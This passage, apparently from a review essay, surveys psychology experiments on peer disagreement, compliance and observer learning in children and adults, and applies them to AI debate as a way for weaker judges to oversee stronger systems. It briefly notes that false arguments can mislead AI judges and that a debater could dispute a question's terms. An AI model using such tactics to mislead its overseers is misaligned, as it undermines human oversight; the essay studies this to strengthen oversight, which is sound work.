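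Other experiments support the finding that attacks on competence do harm. *Conflits et apprentissage. Régulation des conflits sociocognitifs et apprentissage*, a 2008 review by Buchs, Darnon and colleagues, describes one by Monteil and Chambres. People learned well from a partner who contradicted them in a friendly way, but did worse with one who contradicted them irritably than they would have alone. In 2007 Darnon, Doll and Butera had students exchange answers by computer with a fictitious partner. The students learned more when the partner wondered whether another answer might be right than when the partner told them they were wrong.

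These experiments provoked people to defend themselves, which may be worse for learning than giving in. A person who gives in skips the work of reconciling two answers, but a person busy proving their ability may have too little attention left even for the text. Darnon and colleagues offer this explanation but call it speculative because they did not test compliance.

### What people want from a discussion

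Some people can be told they're wrong without taking offence. One reason may be their achievement goals, psychologists' term for what a person hopes to get out of a task. A student with mastery goals wants to understand the material. A student with performance goals wants to do better than others (performance-approach) or to avoid doing worse (performance-avoidance).

In *Mastery and Performance Goals Predict Epistemic and Relational Conflict Regulation*, Darnon, Muller and colleagues asked 51 psychology students in 2006 about their goals, then had them imagine talking to someone who disagreed with them about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Students with stronger mastery goals were more likely to say they would try to understand and combine the two views. Those with stronger performance goals, here meaning the wish to do better than others, were more likely to say they would try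 to show they were right.

The researchers also staged an argument, because people may not know or admit how they would behave in one. They had 63 teenagers discuss a text by computer with a partner who did not exist. Three of the partner's four replies contradicted the student with a plausible but wrong answer. Students with stronger mastery goals thought the partner more competent, while those with stronger performance goals thought themselves more competent. Two weeks later, the researchers offered everyone a fuller version of the text and their mark on a test. Students with strong mastery goals were more likely to ask for the text, and those with strong performance goals were more likely to ask for the mark.

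Students who care about understanding may differ from others in many ways, so these results can't show that the goals cause the behaviour. In *Achievement Goals in Social Interactions*, Darnon, Butera and Harackiewicz (2007) avoided this problem by assigning the goals. They told some students that they were there to learn (a mastery goal), told others to try to outperform most students, and gave the rest no goal. When the supposed partner disagreed, students with the mastery goal learned more than either of the other groups. When the partner agreed, the assigned goals made no difference.

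Sommet, Darnon and colleagues (2014), in *Performance goals in conflictual social interactions*, asked why some people with performance goals hold to their own view in a disagreement while others give way. In one study, 36 students worked in pairs on a text about how people remember lists of words. One partner read that people best remember the first words on a list, and the other read that they best remember the last. Both effects are real, and a U-shaped graph shows them together. After discussing the text for five minutes, each student rated four graphs: their own, their partner's, the U-shaped one and an incorrect one.

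The U-shape averaged 4.78 out of 7, compared with 3.83 for the student's own graph and 3.13 for the partner's, so many students saw merit in combining the two. But students who were keener to outperform others favoured their own graph more, while those who were more afraid of doing worse than others favoured their partner's more.

In another study, the researchers assigned these goals to 44 students and asked them about their discussions. Among students told to outperform others, those who noticed more disagreement also reported more competitive behaviour. Disagreement was associated with less yielding in this group and with more yielding among students told to avoid doing badly. These two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from zero. The link between wanting to win and refusing to yield is therefore better established than the link between fear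 of failure and yielding, although the researchers found signs of the latter in all three of their studies.

### Partners who seem to know more

A more competent partner can explain more but is also more threatening. In *To Confirm or to Conform?* (2015), Sommet, Darnon and Butera tested how people react to such a partner, using the same texts about word lists. They told 139 university students that their partner in an online exchange of views was either another undergraduate or a doctoral student. The partner was fictitious and always disagreed.

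When students thought they were talking to an equal, their performance goals did not predict how they handled the disagreement. When they thought they were talking to a doctoral student, those who wanted to outperform others defended their own answer more, and those who feared doing worse yielded more. Seventy vocational-school students showed a similar pattern when told either to outperform most students or to avoid doing worse than most. A partner's superior status seems to bring out whichever relational response a person is already inclined towards, so it does not make everybody submit.

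Status also depends on more than competence. According to Buchs and colleagues, Psaltis and Duveen found in 2006 that children were especially likely to comply when a more advanced boy was paired with a less advanced girl. Sommet and colleagues report that when the girl was more advanced, boys tended to stick to their own answer. Fourth-year university students have likewise resisted a teacher who contradicted them in a threatening way.

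Teachers can make compliance more likely without meaning to. Buchs and colleagues describe studies in which a university teacher contradicted students' beliefs and the students had to divide a fixed number of competence points between themselves and the teacher. The students had to acknowledge that they were less competent, and they went along with the teacher without making the information their own. In other studies, researchers first used a box with openings on two of its faces to explain that different views of the same thing can complement each other. Participants then felt less threatened by a competent person who disagreed and worked through the problem more thoroughly.

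Authority can also help learners. The same review covers experiments in which students who were new to university, or who thought themselves less able, benefited more from a directive teacher who told them what they needed to know. More advanced and more confident students did better with a democratic teacher. Beginners may have too little to contribute to an argument between equals, which would limit how far Piaget's preference for equals applies.

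### Agreement that does not last

Children's compliance often looks like success until somebody tests them alone. Suppose a six-year-old says that the sausage has more clay, an adult disagrees, and the child says, "All right, it's the same." Agreeing ends the dispute, so the child no longer needs to think about the sausage's thickness. A week later, alone with a new piece of clay, the child may well judge the amount by length again.

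In several experiments between the mid-1970s and the end of the 1980s, Geneva psychologists and their colleagues found that children copied the answer of a partner who disagreed with them when that partner was an adult, one of their own parents or a more advanced child. Sommet and colleagues, summarizing these studies, describe the copying as superficial and short-lived. Darnon and colleagues add that only children who had confronted the two points of view made lasting progress. However, the researchers classified the children by how they behaved, so those who argued back may already have been closer to understanding the problem.

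Silverman and Stone's nonconservers kept their copied answers for a month. A delayed test can therefore miss some compliance if it scores only the answers and not the child's own reasons.

An adult can also prevent compliance by questioning children even after they have agreed, as in the 1981 village experiment. Psaltis and Duveen, cited by Buchs and colleagues, later found that a less advanced child was more likely to progress if the more advanced one asked whether they had understood. A pair can easily skip this step, since both partners already have what they need to finish the task. AI models that yield to one another can skip it just as easily, even if no fear of looking foolish is involved.

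### Constructive controversy

A teacher can't easily change what students want or make them forget who is top of the class, but can organise the argument so that these things matter less. David and Roger Johnson, educational psychologists at the University of Minnesota, have studied a way of doing this called constructive controversy. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, illustrate it with a history class discussing whether civil disobedience is constructive or destructive in a democracy. The teacher divides the students into groups of four, splits each group into two pairs and assigns each pair a side. They then go through five steps:

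1. Each pair researches its assigned position and prepares the best case for it.
2. The pairs present their cases to each other. The listeners take notes and ask about anything they don't understand.
3. They argue. Each pair challenges the other's evidence and reasoning, and answers attacks on its own.
4. They swap sides, and each pair makes the best case it can for the position it has just attacked.
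5. All four drop their positions and look for a conclusion they can agree on that draws on the best evidence from both sides. They write a joint report, and then each student takes a test on both positions.

Johnson and colleagues explain the benefits much as Piaget might have. Students begin with a confident opinion based on limited information. Having to defend a position makes them think harder about it, and hearing a good case for the other side makes them less sure. The uncertainty makes them curious, so they look for more information and better reasoning.

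The procedure also weakens several motives for relational regulation. Because the teacher assigned the positions, a student who loses an argument has less reason to feel stupid. Students also swap sides, so they have no reason to stay loyal to one, and they can't argue the other side well unless they have listened to it. Giving in early doesn't help much, because each student takes the test alone. These inferences from the design are plausible, but the comparisons below do not test the steps separately.

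Students also have to learn to criticise an idea while showing respect for the person who holds it. Johnson and colleagues report that people who feel their competence is under attack become more committed to their own ideas and reject the other person's information. They are more willing to use that information when the other person disagrees but acknowledges their competence.

The Johnsons compared constructive controversy with three alternatives. In classroom debate, students argue for different positions and a judge decides who presented best. In concurrence-seeking, a group avoids disagreement and compromises quickly. In individual work, students study the material alone. The table gives the average advantage of constructive controversy in standard deviations, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

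| Outcome | Over classroom debate | Over concurrence-seeking | Over individual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.40 (6) | 0.68 (15) | 0.87 (19) |
| Reasoning | 1.35 (1) | 0.62 (2) | 0.90 (15) |
| Understanding the other perspective | 0.22 (2) | 0.91 (9) | 0.86 (1) |
| Motivation to learn more | 0.45 (5) | 0.75 (12) | 0.71 (4) |
| Liking one another | 0.72 (6) | 0.24 (8) | 0.81 (3) |

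Constructive controversy's advantages over concurrence-seeking and individual work are large for an educational method, and those for achievement come from a fair number of comparisons. There is much less evidence that it outperforms classroom debate. The striking figure for reasoning comes from one comparison. The six effect sizes for achievement have a standard deviation (0.43) about as large as their average, so constructive controversy may have had little or no advantage in some of those comparisons. The people who promote the method also did much of this research and combined the results.

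Results also differ between individual experiments. In *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981), Smith, Johnson and Johnson assigned 84 sixth-graders to constructive controversy, concurrence-seeking or individual study, and gave all of them material on both sides of two controversial issues. The controversy groups learned and remembered the most. In *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups* (1984), the same researchers had 36 engineering students discuss hazardous waste and energy production for five days each. Those who argued scored about the same on the tests as those who sought agreement. The sample was small, but the result suggests that controversy does not help every group.

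AI debate is more like classroom debate than constructive controversy, since someone assigns the positions, an outsider picks a winner, and nobody swaps sides or looks for a synthesis. However, the Johnsons measured what the students who argued had learned, and their judges rewarded the best presentation, so their results do not show how well a judge looking for the correct answer would choose. They do show that people can learn from defending an assigned position, as long as they don't have to defend it to the end.

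### When conflict helps

The experiments on children and students point to seven conditions. Some have much better support than others.

- The partners give different answers and can't overlook the fact. Two children who used the same strategy on the toy village made no progress together. In an experiment that Darnon and colleagues describe, Mugny, Giroud and Doise found that children progressed when a confederate and the experimenter both insisted on the difference between two answers, but not when the confederate merely mentioned another solution.
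- Each partner can follow the other's reasoning. Almost no child improved after arguing with an adult who had arranged the village absurdly. Buchs and colleagues add that children need certain basic cognitive and social skills before a conflict over a particular idea can teach them anything.
- The partners have some means of settling the matter. The students with the decimals had a calculator, for example. Bryant's objection applies where the partners have nothing but the contradiction.
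- Both partners take part and give reasons. In the after-the-fact comparison by Bearison and colleagues, only children who had between five and eight conflicts with explanations gained more than a control group. Progress also suffered in other studies when the researchers imposed a leader or when one child made all the decisions.
- Neither partner's competence is under attack. This condition has direct experimental support, from the hostile confederate and from Monteil and Chambres. But their results show more clearly that threats do harm than that a polite disagreement is better than none.
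- The partners want to understand the problem more than they want to outdo each other. The best evidence is the 2007 experiment in which the researchers assigned students their goals.
- They need a joint answer, but neither can get one just by giving in. In the studies that Tenenbaum, Winstone and colleagues (2020), in *How Effective Is Peer Interaction in Facilitating Learning?*, combined, working with peers helped more when researchers told children to reach a consensus. The adult in the village experiment kept children from simply giving in by continuing to argue, and constructive controversy discourages it by testing every student on both positions.

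## Whether the partner who is right prevails

When one child gives in to another, the answer they settle on may be right or wrong. If a false answer is as easy to defend as a true one, a judge who hears both sides of an AI debate will do no better than chance, so the debater with the true answer needs an advantage. Peer studies are a good place to look for one, because the psychologists knew which child was right and could see who persuaded whom.

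### Conservers against nonconservers

In 1975 Scott Miller and Celia Brownell paired second-grade conservers with second-grade nonconservers and had them argue about conservation problems. *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children* (Mercier, 2011) reports that the nonconservers were much more likely to adopt the conservers' answer than the reverse. The conservers were not as persuasive on other questions, so they didn't win just because they were more forceful or popular. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who thinks human reasoning evolved for argument, concludes that even young children can tell a good argument from a poor one.

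In *Processes and consequences of peer collaboration*, Jonathan Tudge (1992) cites the same experiment and agrees that social dominance does not explain the conservers' success, but he attributes it to their certainty. A conserver sees that the amount has to be the same, whereas a nonconserver is only judging by appearance. If he is right, the nonconserver may be responding to the other child's conviction as much as to the reasons. The questions on other subjects can't settle this, because a conserver would be unusually certain only about conservation.

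James Russell found in 1982 that conservers gave logical justifications for their answers and nonconservers rarely did. An AI debater defending a false answer will seldom lack reasons, so the correct side had an easier task in these arguments than it would in an AI debate.

### The balance beam

Tudge looked for a task on which the child who understood more was not always the more confident one. He used a beam on a central pivot, with pegs at equal distances along both arms. He put weights on one peg on each side while wooden blocks held the beam level, then asked the children which way it would tip when he removed the blocks. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot. None of the children used it, but most followed a simpler rule, and Tudge ranked these rules from 1 to 5.

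A child using Rule 2 counts the weights and ignores distance. A child using Rule 4 also counts them, but looks at distance when the numbers are equal. Both rules always give a definite prediction, while Rules 1, 3 and 5 leave the child guessing on some problems. A child using Rule 5 knows that distance can matter even when the numbers differ, but not how to weigh number against distance. This child understands more than a Rule 4 child but is probably less sure.

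The experiment included 153 children aged five to nine. Some worked alone, some with a partner who used the same rule, and some with a partner one or two rules away. When partners made different predictions, they had to explain their reasons and agree on one. Tudge never removed the blocks, so the children never found out which prediction was right. He tested each child alone a few days later and again at least four weeks after that.

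By the last test, the average for children with a more advanced partner had risen from 2.42 to 3.11. But the average for children with a less advanced partner had fallen from 4.29 to 3.65, and the losses were as lasting as the gains. Children who had worked alone still averaged 3.00. The results for the unequal pairs depended on which partner had a rule that always gave an answer.

| Whose rule always gave an answer? | Pairs | One or both improved | One or both declined | No change |
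|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the more advanced child's | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the less advanced child's | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Both children's | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Neither child's | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The six pairs in the top row resemble a conserver paired with a nonconserver, and in all six the better rule prevailed. In the other 29 pairs, improvement and decline were equally common. When both children had a definite rule, the better rule had no visible advantage. These numbers are small, and Tudge did not measure confidence but assumed that a rule without gaps would make a child more confident.

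Some of the decline might have happened without a partner, since children who do unusually well on one test tend to do worse on the next. Four of the eight Rule 5 children who worked alone dropped to a lower rule, as did three of the eight who worked with a less advanced partner. That explanation doesn't fit the Rule 4 children. None of the eight who worked alone declined, but the Rule 4 child declined in seven of the 12 pairs with a Rule 2 partner.

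Their partners had apparently convinced these children. Tudge separated children who adopted their partner's reasoning from those who gave way to get on to the next problem. More advanced children who accepted the weaker reasoning fell by an average of 1.33 rules and still held the wrong idea at the delayed test, while those who did not accept it stayed about where they were.

### Letting the beam tip

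Tudge suspected that the losses depended on the lack of feedback. An adult had also sat through each session without objecting to anything, and the children may well have taken this silence for approval. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Collaborative Problem Solving with and without Feedback*, Tudge, Winterhoff and Hogan (1996) gave the beam problems to 180 children aged six to nine and let two-thirds of them get feedback from the beam. These children improved significantly more than the rest. Having a partner helped the children who got no feedback but made no difference to those who did.

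That last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where a partner was about as likely to do harm as good, so it is uncertain how often children mislead each other. In both experiments, a partner with better reasoning helped only if the other child took that reasoning in. When children can see from the beam which answer is right, it hardly matters who argues better.

Iris Levin and Sara Druyan found in 1993 that wrong answers can spread between schoolchildren when the problem involves a common misconception about science. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) summarises the results. On one of Piaget's problems, children who knew the answer often convinced their classmates, but they had also been more confident from the start. On other problems the more confident children were wrong, and they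 convinced their classmates too. If Levin and Druyan had used only the first kind of problem, the children would have seemed to convince their classmates because they were right.

### Answers that a group can demonstrate

The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent much of his career on the question of when one correct member is enough for a group. He distinguished intellective tasks, which have an answer that somebody can show to be correct, from judgmental tasks, such as matters of taste, which do not. In 1986 he and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

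1. The group agrees on a system of ideas for dealing with the problem, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the correct answer when somebody proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

When all four hold, a group tends to adopt the answer of a member who has understood the problem, even if everyone else began with a different one. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins".

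The clay task comes close to meeting the conditions for a six-year-old. A partner who says "Nobody took any away" is appealing to something both children saw, and a child on the verge of understanding conservation can see why it matters. The beam problems do not meet the conditions, at least while the blocks are in place. "This side is further out" is true, but a Rule 2 child does not yet believe that distance counts, and the partner cannot prove that it does.

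Among adults, the effect can be large when the conditions are met. The selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the A, often with the 4. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

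David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to American college students in 1998. Trouche and colleagues recount that only 10% to 20% of people solve it alone, but 70% to 80% of the students solved it after discussing it in small groups. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies which found that most people, and specialists too, do not expect discussion to help this much. But the decisive argument is very easy to check once somebody has made it, because you only have to imagine an A on the back of the 7.

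### Arguments against confidence

Adults may still follow whoever sounds surest. In 1997 Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs solve easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that the only person with the right answer sometimes didn't share it because they weren't sure of it.

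Trouche and colleagues tried to separate the two influences. They chose problems on which arguments were likely to matter most, so their results show what people can do with a good argument rather than what usually happens in meetings. In most of the experiments, they counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it, because someone who had guessed correctly could not show why the answer was right.

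In one of their puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that nobody can tell, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Linda is married.

The researchers asked people to solve a puzzle, then showed them a short written argument from an earlier participant for the opposite answer. The text didn't indicate how sure that participant had been. In one version, people read an argument for each side.

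| What people read | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One opposing argument, on three short mathematics puzzles | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| One opposing argument, on the marriage puzzle | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| An argument for each side, on the marriage puzzle | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| One opposing argument picked at random, on the marriage puzzle | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

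(The mathematics row counts answers, since each person solved three puzzles.)

Nobody who had understood a problem gave up the right answer. Of the 65 who changed their minds in the second row, 62 could then explain the right answer themselves, so they had not just deferred to a stranger. People were not fooled by the argument's wording either. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the answer really could not be determined, only one of 26 people accepted the same argument for "yes", which was now invalid.

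Of those who began with the wrong answer to the marriage puzzle, the more confident half were about as likely to change their minds as the less confident half (42% against 36%). People who rated their own reasons highly were more likely to change than those who rated them lower (46% against 30%). Tudge mentions a similar result in children. Smith and Murray found in 1985 that the nonconservers who improved were those who thought their wrong answer had to be true. Perhaps it is easier to see where a definite reason fails than to see what is wrong with a vague impression. But a smaller repeat of the marriage puzzle showed only a non-significant difference in the same direction.

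The researchers then gave the marriage puzzle to 98 students in Switzerland, first alone and then in discussion groups of three to five, and analysed 22 of the 25 groups. Of the students in these groups, 22% solved it alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussion. Eleven groups had at least one member who had already solved it, and all 11 adopted the right answer, although in four of them someone else had been the most confident. In five of the 11, a single student convinced companions who had all agreed on the wrong answer. Three more groups worked it out even though every member had started out wrong. Ten-year-olds in a further experiment behaved in much the same way.

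The finding that the right answer always prevailed depends partly on which groups the researchers counted. They excluded one group in which a student had found the right answer but failed to persuade the others. That group had objected that "married" and "not married" don't cover every case, since a widower might fit neither, and the researchers thought the objection defensible. Laughlin's first condition failed here because the group no longer agreed on the terms of the puzzle. A clever debater could deliberately dispute the terms in the same way.

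At least 21 students also agreed to the right answer in their groups without learning to apply the reasoning reliably. Afterwards each student worked alone on two new puzzles, one of which really could not be settled, so answering "yes" to both would not work. Fifty-five students had endorsed the right answer in their groups, but only 34 of the 87 solved both new puzzles. This was still significantly more than the 19 who had solved the original puzzle alone.

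Exchanging reasons seems essential. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct but counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### Recognising a reason and refuting a lie

The right answer wins, then, where the listener can recognise a good reason once somebody has stated it, even if the listener could not have found it alone. Most of the students who accepted the argument about Linda had failed to think of it, which is encouraging for AI debate because it depends on judges who know less than the debaters. A judge only has to evaluate arguments. Mercier argues in a review of the field that people evaluate arguments differently from how they produce their own, and that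 debate improves reasoning because it gives them more evaluating to do.

Irving and colleagues based AI debate on a related premise, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent under questioning while an opponent needs to expose only one flaw. That premise concerns how hard each debater has to work, but the peer studies suggest that what the listener can check also matters. "This side is further out" refutes a child who only counts the weights on the beam, and it persuades a listener who knows that distance matters or who can watch the beam tip. Any other listener can't tell which child is right, and a false objection to a true answer is just as easy to make.

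Even a reason that anybody could check may not be enough to persuade people. Those who read arguments for both sides of the marriage puzzle were in a position somewhat like a judge's, and only 26 of the 55 ended up with the right answer. Unlike a judge, they had already committed themselves to an answer, usually the wrong one. They also had nobody to answer their doubts, and the groups that could talk did better. A judge may need several rounds of replies, rather than one statement from each debater, to see which has the better case.

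AI debate would remove one obstacle that peers face, because the debater with the right answer cannot keep quiet out of shyness. In other ways it makes the judge's job harder, and wrong arguments have already misled AI judges. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion works best when people disagree but have common incentives, which two debaters competing for a verdict lack. The judge also can't use the debaters' confidence as a guide, because they argue for assigned answers. In Zarnoth and Sniezek's experiment, confidence pointed to the right partner in two pairs out of three.

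The greater difficulty is that developers want debate for questions the judge cannot fully check, where Laughlin's third condition is most likely to fail. The debater with the true answer would have to narrow the dispute to something the judge can verify, such as a line in the sailor's story or one step in a calculation. If no such point exists, the judge is in the same position as the children with the blocked beam.

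## What a person gains by watching others disagree

A judge who reads an AI debate doesn't have to persuade a partner or defend an answer. Some of the peer experiments put children in much the same position to test whether they could learn as much by watching a disagreement as by taking part in one. The results vary widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on what the onlookers had to do and whether anyone resolved the disagreement in front of them.

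### Children at the edge of the room

Botvin and Murray's 1975 experiment is the most encouraging for onlookers because children who watched a group argue gained as much as the children in it. According to Bodlakova Ward, three conservers and two nonconservers had five minutes to discuss a conservation problem, explain their reasons to each other and agree on an answer. Other nonconservers watched from about ten feet away, and the experimenter even distracted them by chatting about school.

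The watchers may have picked up the right answer and the reasons for it. They may also have felt the conflict themselves, because they had just heard children from the year above contradict what they believed. Botvin and Murray preferred the first explanation but admitted that the second was possible, and their experiment can't distinguish between them. The dispute was also easy to follow. Most of the group knew the answer and everyone had to agree in the end, so a child could learn a lot just by noticing which side won.

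Weinstein got the opposite result. He seated a third child near each of his 20 pairs, with a clear view of the children and the materials, and told the child, "Please just watch these two children play these games." The watcher heard everything the pair said but took no part. About two weeks later, nonconservers who had watched averaged 0.60 out of 6, compared with 3.65 for those who had talked and 0.20 for those who had worked alone. Watchers who had started at the intermediate level dropped slightly, from 2.10 to 1.70.

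Weinstein concluded that children have to coordinate their own view with somebody else's, and that hearing others do it isn't enough. Bodlakova Ward offers a more mundane explanation. The children in the pairs had to agree on an answer, so they had a reason to listen, while the watchers may have got bored. Weinstein noticed many of the watchers nodding or shaking their heads at what they heard, which suggests that they were following the discussion and had opinions about it, although nobody asked them what they thought.

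Weinstein also left conservers out of his pairs, so his watchers heard fewer good explanations than Botvin and Murray's did. Six of his pairs never disagreed aloud, and he had only ten watchers at each level. His result is therefore weak evidence that watching an argument is useless in general, but it does show that a child can learn almost nothing from watching a discussion that helps both participants.

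### Two women and a ball of Play-Doh

Bodlakova Ward used filmed conversations because live ones are hard to control. She tested 118 kindergarten and first-grade children in New York, left out the 18 who already conserved, and randomly assigned the other 100 to four groups of 25. Their average age was six years and five months.

Three of the groups watched a video of two women answering questions about weight. A man showed them two balls of Play-Doh, rolled one into a sausage, and asked each woman whether the pieces still weighed the same. A woman who answered correctly explained that the balls had weighed the same before and that he hadn't taken any away. A woman who answered incorrectly said the sausage weighed more because it was bigger now. Three more problems followed, including one in which the balls were unequal from the start, to catch children who had merely learned to say "the same".

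Three groups each watched a different video, and a fourth watched none. In one video, the women never disagreed and both were always right. In another they disagreed on two of the four problems, and in the third they disagreed on all four.

After each problem the experimenter paused the tape, showed the child a similar problem with real Play-Doh, and asked what each woman would say about it. She then tested the child on new Play-Doh problems and, to check for transfer, on problems with corn poured into glasses of different shapes. About three weeks later she repeated both tests. A child earned one point for each correct answer with a sound reason, up to four per test.

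| Average score out of 4 | Women always agreed | Disagreed on half | Always disagreed | No video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the women's answers | 3.12 | 1.32 | 0.56 | (not asked) |
| Play-Doh, straight afterwards | 3.12 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Play-Doh, three weeks later | 3.20 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Corn, straight afterwards | 1.76 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Corn, three weeks later | 2.48 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

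Only the children who saw the women agree learned to conserve. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so watching two adults disagree was little better than watching nothing. The successful children had learned the idea and not only a phrase, because they could apply it to corn, and they were better at this after three weeks than on the first day.

In the video with constant disagreement, one of the women gave the correct answer and the reason for it on every problem. Strangely, when the children made their predictions moments later, they usually didn't expect either woman to do so again. When they got a prediction wrong after a disagreement, they expected both women to say that the changed piece weighed more, as most of the children themselves believed.

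Bodlakova Ward found that children who predicted the women's answers well also did well on the later tests, and she took this as evidence that they had learned a rule by observation. The link is strong (a correlation of 0.85 with the first Play-Doh test), but this is partly because the predictions and the tests measure some of the same ability. To predict what a conserver will say about a new piece of Play-Doh, and why, a child has to be able to produce a conserver's answer.

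She also asked the children how sure they were, scored out of 16 for each test. On the Play-Doh tests, children who had seen the women disagree half the time were less certain than those who had seen them agree, at 11.9 against 14.2. But those who had seen constant disagreement averaged 14.0. They had learned next to nothing, yet they were almost as confident as the children who had learned the right answer. Bodlakova Ward suspects that they couldn't find a rule in what the women said and went back to their own earlier answers. If she is right, an onlooker who feels sure after a long argument may have ignored it.

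### Disagreement or fewer right answers?

The children who saw more disagreement in the videos also had fewer correct answers to learn from, so disagreement alone may not explain these results, which look bad for AI debate. Of the eight answers the children heard, all were correct when the women always agreed, six when the women disagreed on half the problems, and four when they disagreed on every problem.

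The number of correct answers children heard probably doesn't fully explain their scores. Children who heard six scored much closer to those who heard four than to those who heard eight. But Bodlakova Ward had no group that heard six correct answers without any disagreement, which would be needed to test this.

In the video with constant disagreement, the women also alternated between right and wrong answers, so each was right on two problems and wrong on two. A child could not work out whom to trust, and neither woman's answers reflected a consistent point of view. A debater who defended a different side in each round would confuse adults too.

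An earlier experiment by Barry Zimmerman and Dale Blom (1983), which Bodlakova Ward set out to improve, helps with this problem. In one of their videos, one adult always conserved and the other never did. In another, the two adults disagreed but traded roles. Children who watched either video did not learn significantly more than children who saw no video. Only children who watched two adults agree on the right answer improved. Keeping the roles fixed was therefore not enough, though half of the answers were wrong and nothing in the video showed the children which ones.

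These experiments may also have confused conflict between the two women with conflict between the women and the child. Most of the children thought that the sausage weighed more, so when both women said that it weighed the same, they both contradicted the child on every problem, whereas when the women disagreed, one of them took the child's side. Bodlakova Ward acknowledges that the video without any conflict between the women conflicted most with what the children believed. She doubts that this explains the learning, because her measures of certainty and hesitation showed little sign of inner conflict. But such measures may reveal little about six-year-olds who feel sure of almost everything.

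Weinstein made a different objection to Zimmerman and Blom. He argued that conflict in Piaget's theory is a process in which people resolve contradictions by dealing with each other, and a child who watches two adults give opposite answers isn't doing that. The same objection applies to Bodlakova Ward's videos, in which each woman answered the man's question and gave her reason, but neither replied to the other. Nobody pointed out that a piece can look bigger without weighing more. Both experiments tested what children learn from two contradictory statements, which is less than a debate ought to provide.

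### Two wrong characters in a story

*Conservation through conflict* (McBride, 1991) avoided the problem of counting right answers by using stories that contained none. McBride gave 136 children aged five to eight the standard problems about length and liquid, and the same problems told as stories. Half the children heard stories in which two nonconservers disagreed, and the other half heard stories without conflict.

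Children found the length problem significantly easier when it was told as a story with a conflict than in its standard form. The story without a conflict gave no such advantage, so the children weren't just responding to having a story. Five- and six-year-olds also found the story with a conflict significantly easier than the one without. McBride found no significant differences for the liquid problem.

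Both characters were wrong, so the children could not have copied the right answer from them. The result for length is therefore good evidence that an onlooker can sometimes build a correct answer out of other people's mistakes. The benefit may depend on how easily the mistakes can be combined into the right answer. With length, as in the Geneva experiment with the rulers, somebody who notices both ends of the sticks can see that the differences cancel out. With liquid, a child may realise that one glass is taller and the other wider, but can't see whether the extra width exactly makes up for the missing height. This would explain why the conflict helped with length and not with liquid, although McBride's experiment did not test it.

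McBride measured how well children answered the question in the story, while most of the other researchers measured what children could later do alone. Her measure is closer to a judge's task, since the judge also has to answer the question under dispute. But it doesn't show whether the children understood anything new about length once the story was over.

### What the onlooker does in the meantime

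If onlookers learn little because they have nothing to do, giving them a task should help. In 1977, Claire Charbonneau and Michèle Robert tested several tasks in another experiment that Bodlakova Ward describes. Children watched a video of a woman correctly answering questions about quantity. Between each question and her answer, some children did something unrelated, some did nothing in particular, some thought about their own answer, some said it aloud, and some predicted hers, speaking as if they were "the lady shown on television".

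Every group except the one with the unrelated activity learned a good deal and retained it seven weeks later. The children who predicted the woman's answers scored highest, at 22.4 out of 24, and the other groups scored between 8.4 and 21.2. The clearest lesson is that interrupting children with something irrelevant stops them from learning. This is odd, because Botvin and Murray's watchers learned while somebody talked to them about school.

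The children in Bodlakova Ward's study also had to predict what they would hear, but this did not help them when the women disagreed. Predicting the answers of a woman who is always right is good practice at being right. But a child can guess what each of two disagreeing women will say without considering which has the better reason, and nobody asked the children to consider that.

How much an observer learns also depends on how far ahead the other person is. Weinstein recounts an experiment by Deanna Kuhn (1972), in which children aged four, six and eight watched an adult sort objects at the child's own level, one stage below it, or one or two stages above. Children changed most after watching somebody one stage ahead of them and less after watching somebody two stages ahead. In 1974 Frank Murray similarly found that children who partly understood conservation learned from watching a child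 who fully understood it, while those who did not understand it at all learned nothing. AI debate is meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, so these findings are a warning that a sound argument can still be too advanced for its judge.

Onlookers may also just give in. In 1972, Ted Rosenthal and Barry Zimmerman showed conservers an adult who gave nonconserving answers, and the children started giving such answers themselves, but only on the problems they had watched. Robert and Charbonneau later found that children reversed their answers only when an adult experimenter was in the room. The children had probably taken the video as a hint about what the adults wanted, and changed their answers without changing their understanding. A judge's verdict could change for equally poor reasons, even though neither debater can see the judge or be offended.

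### Asking the onlooker to say who is right

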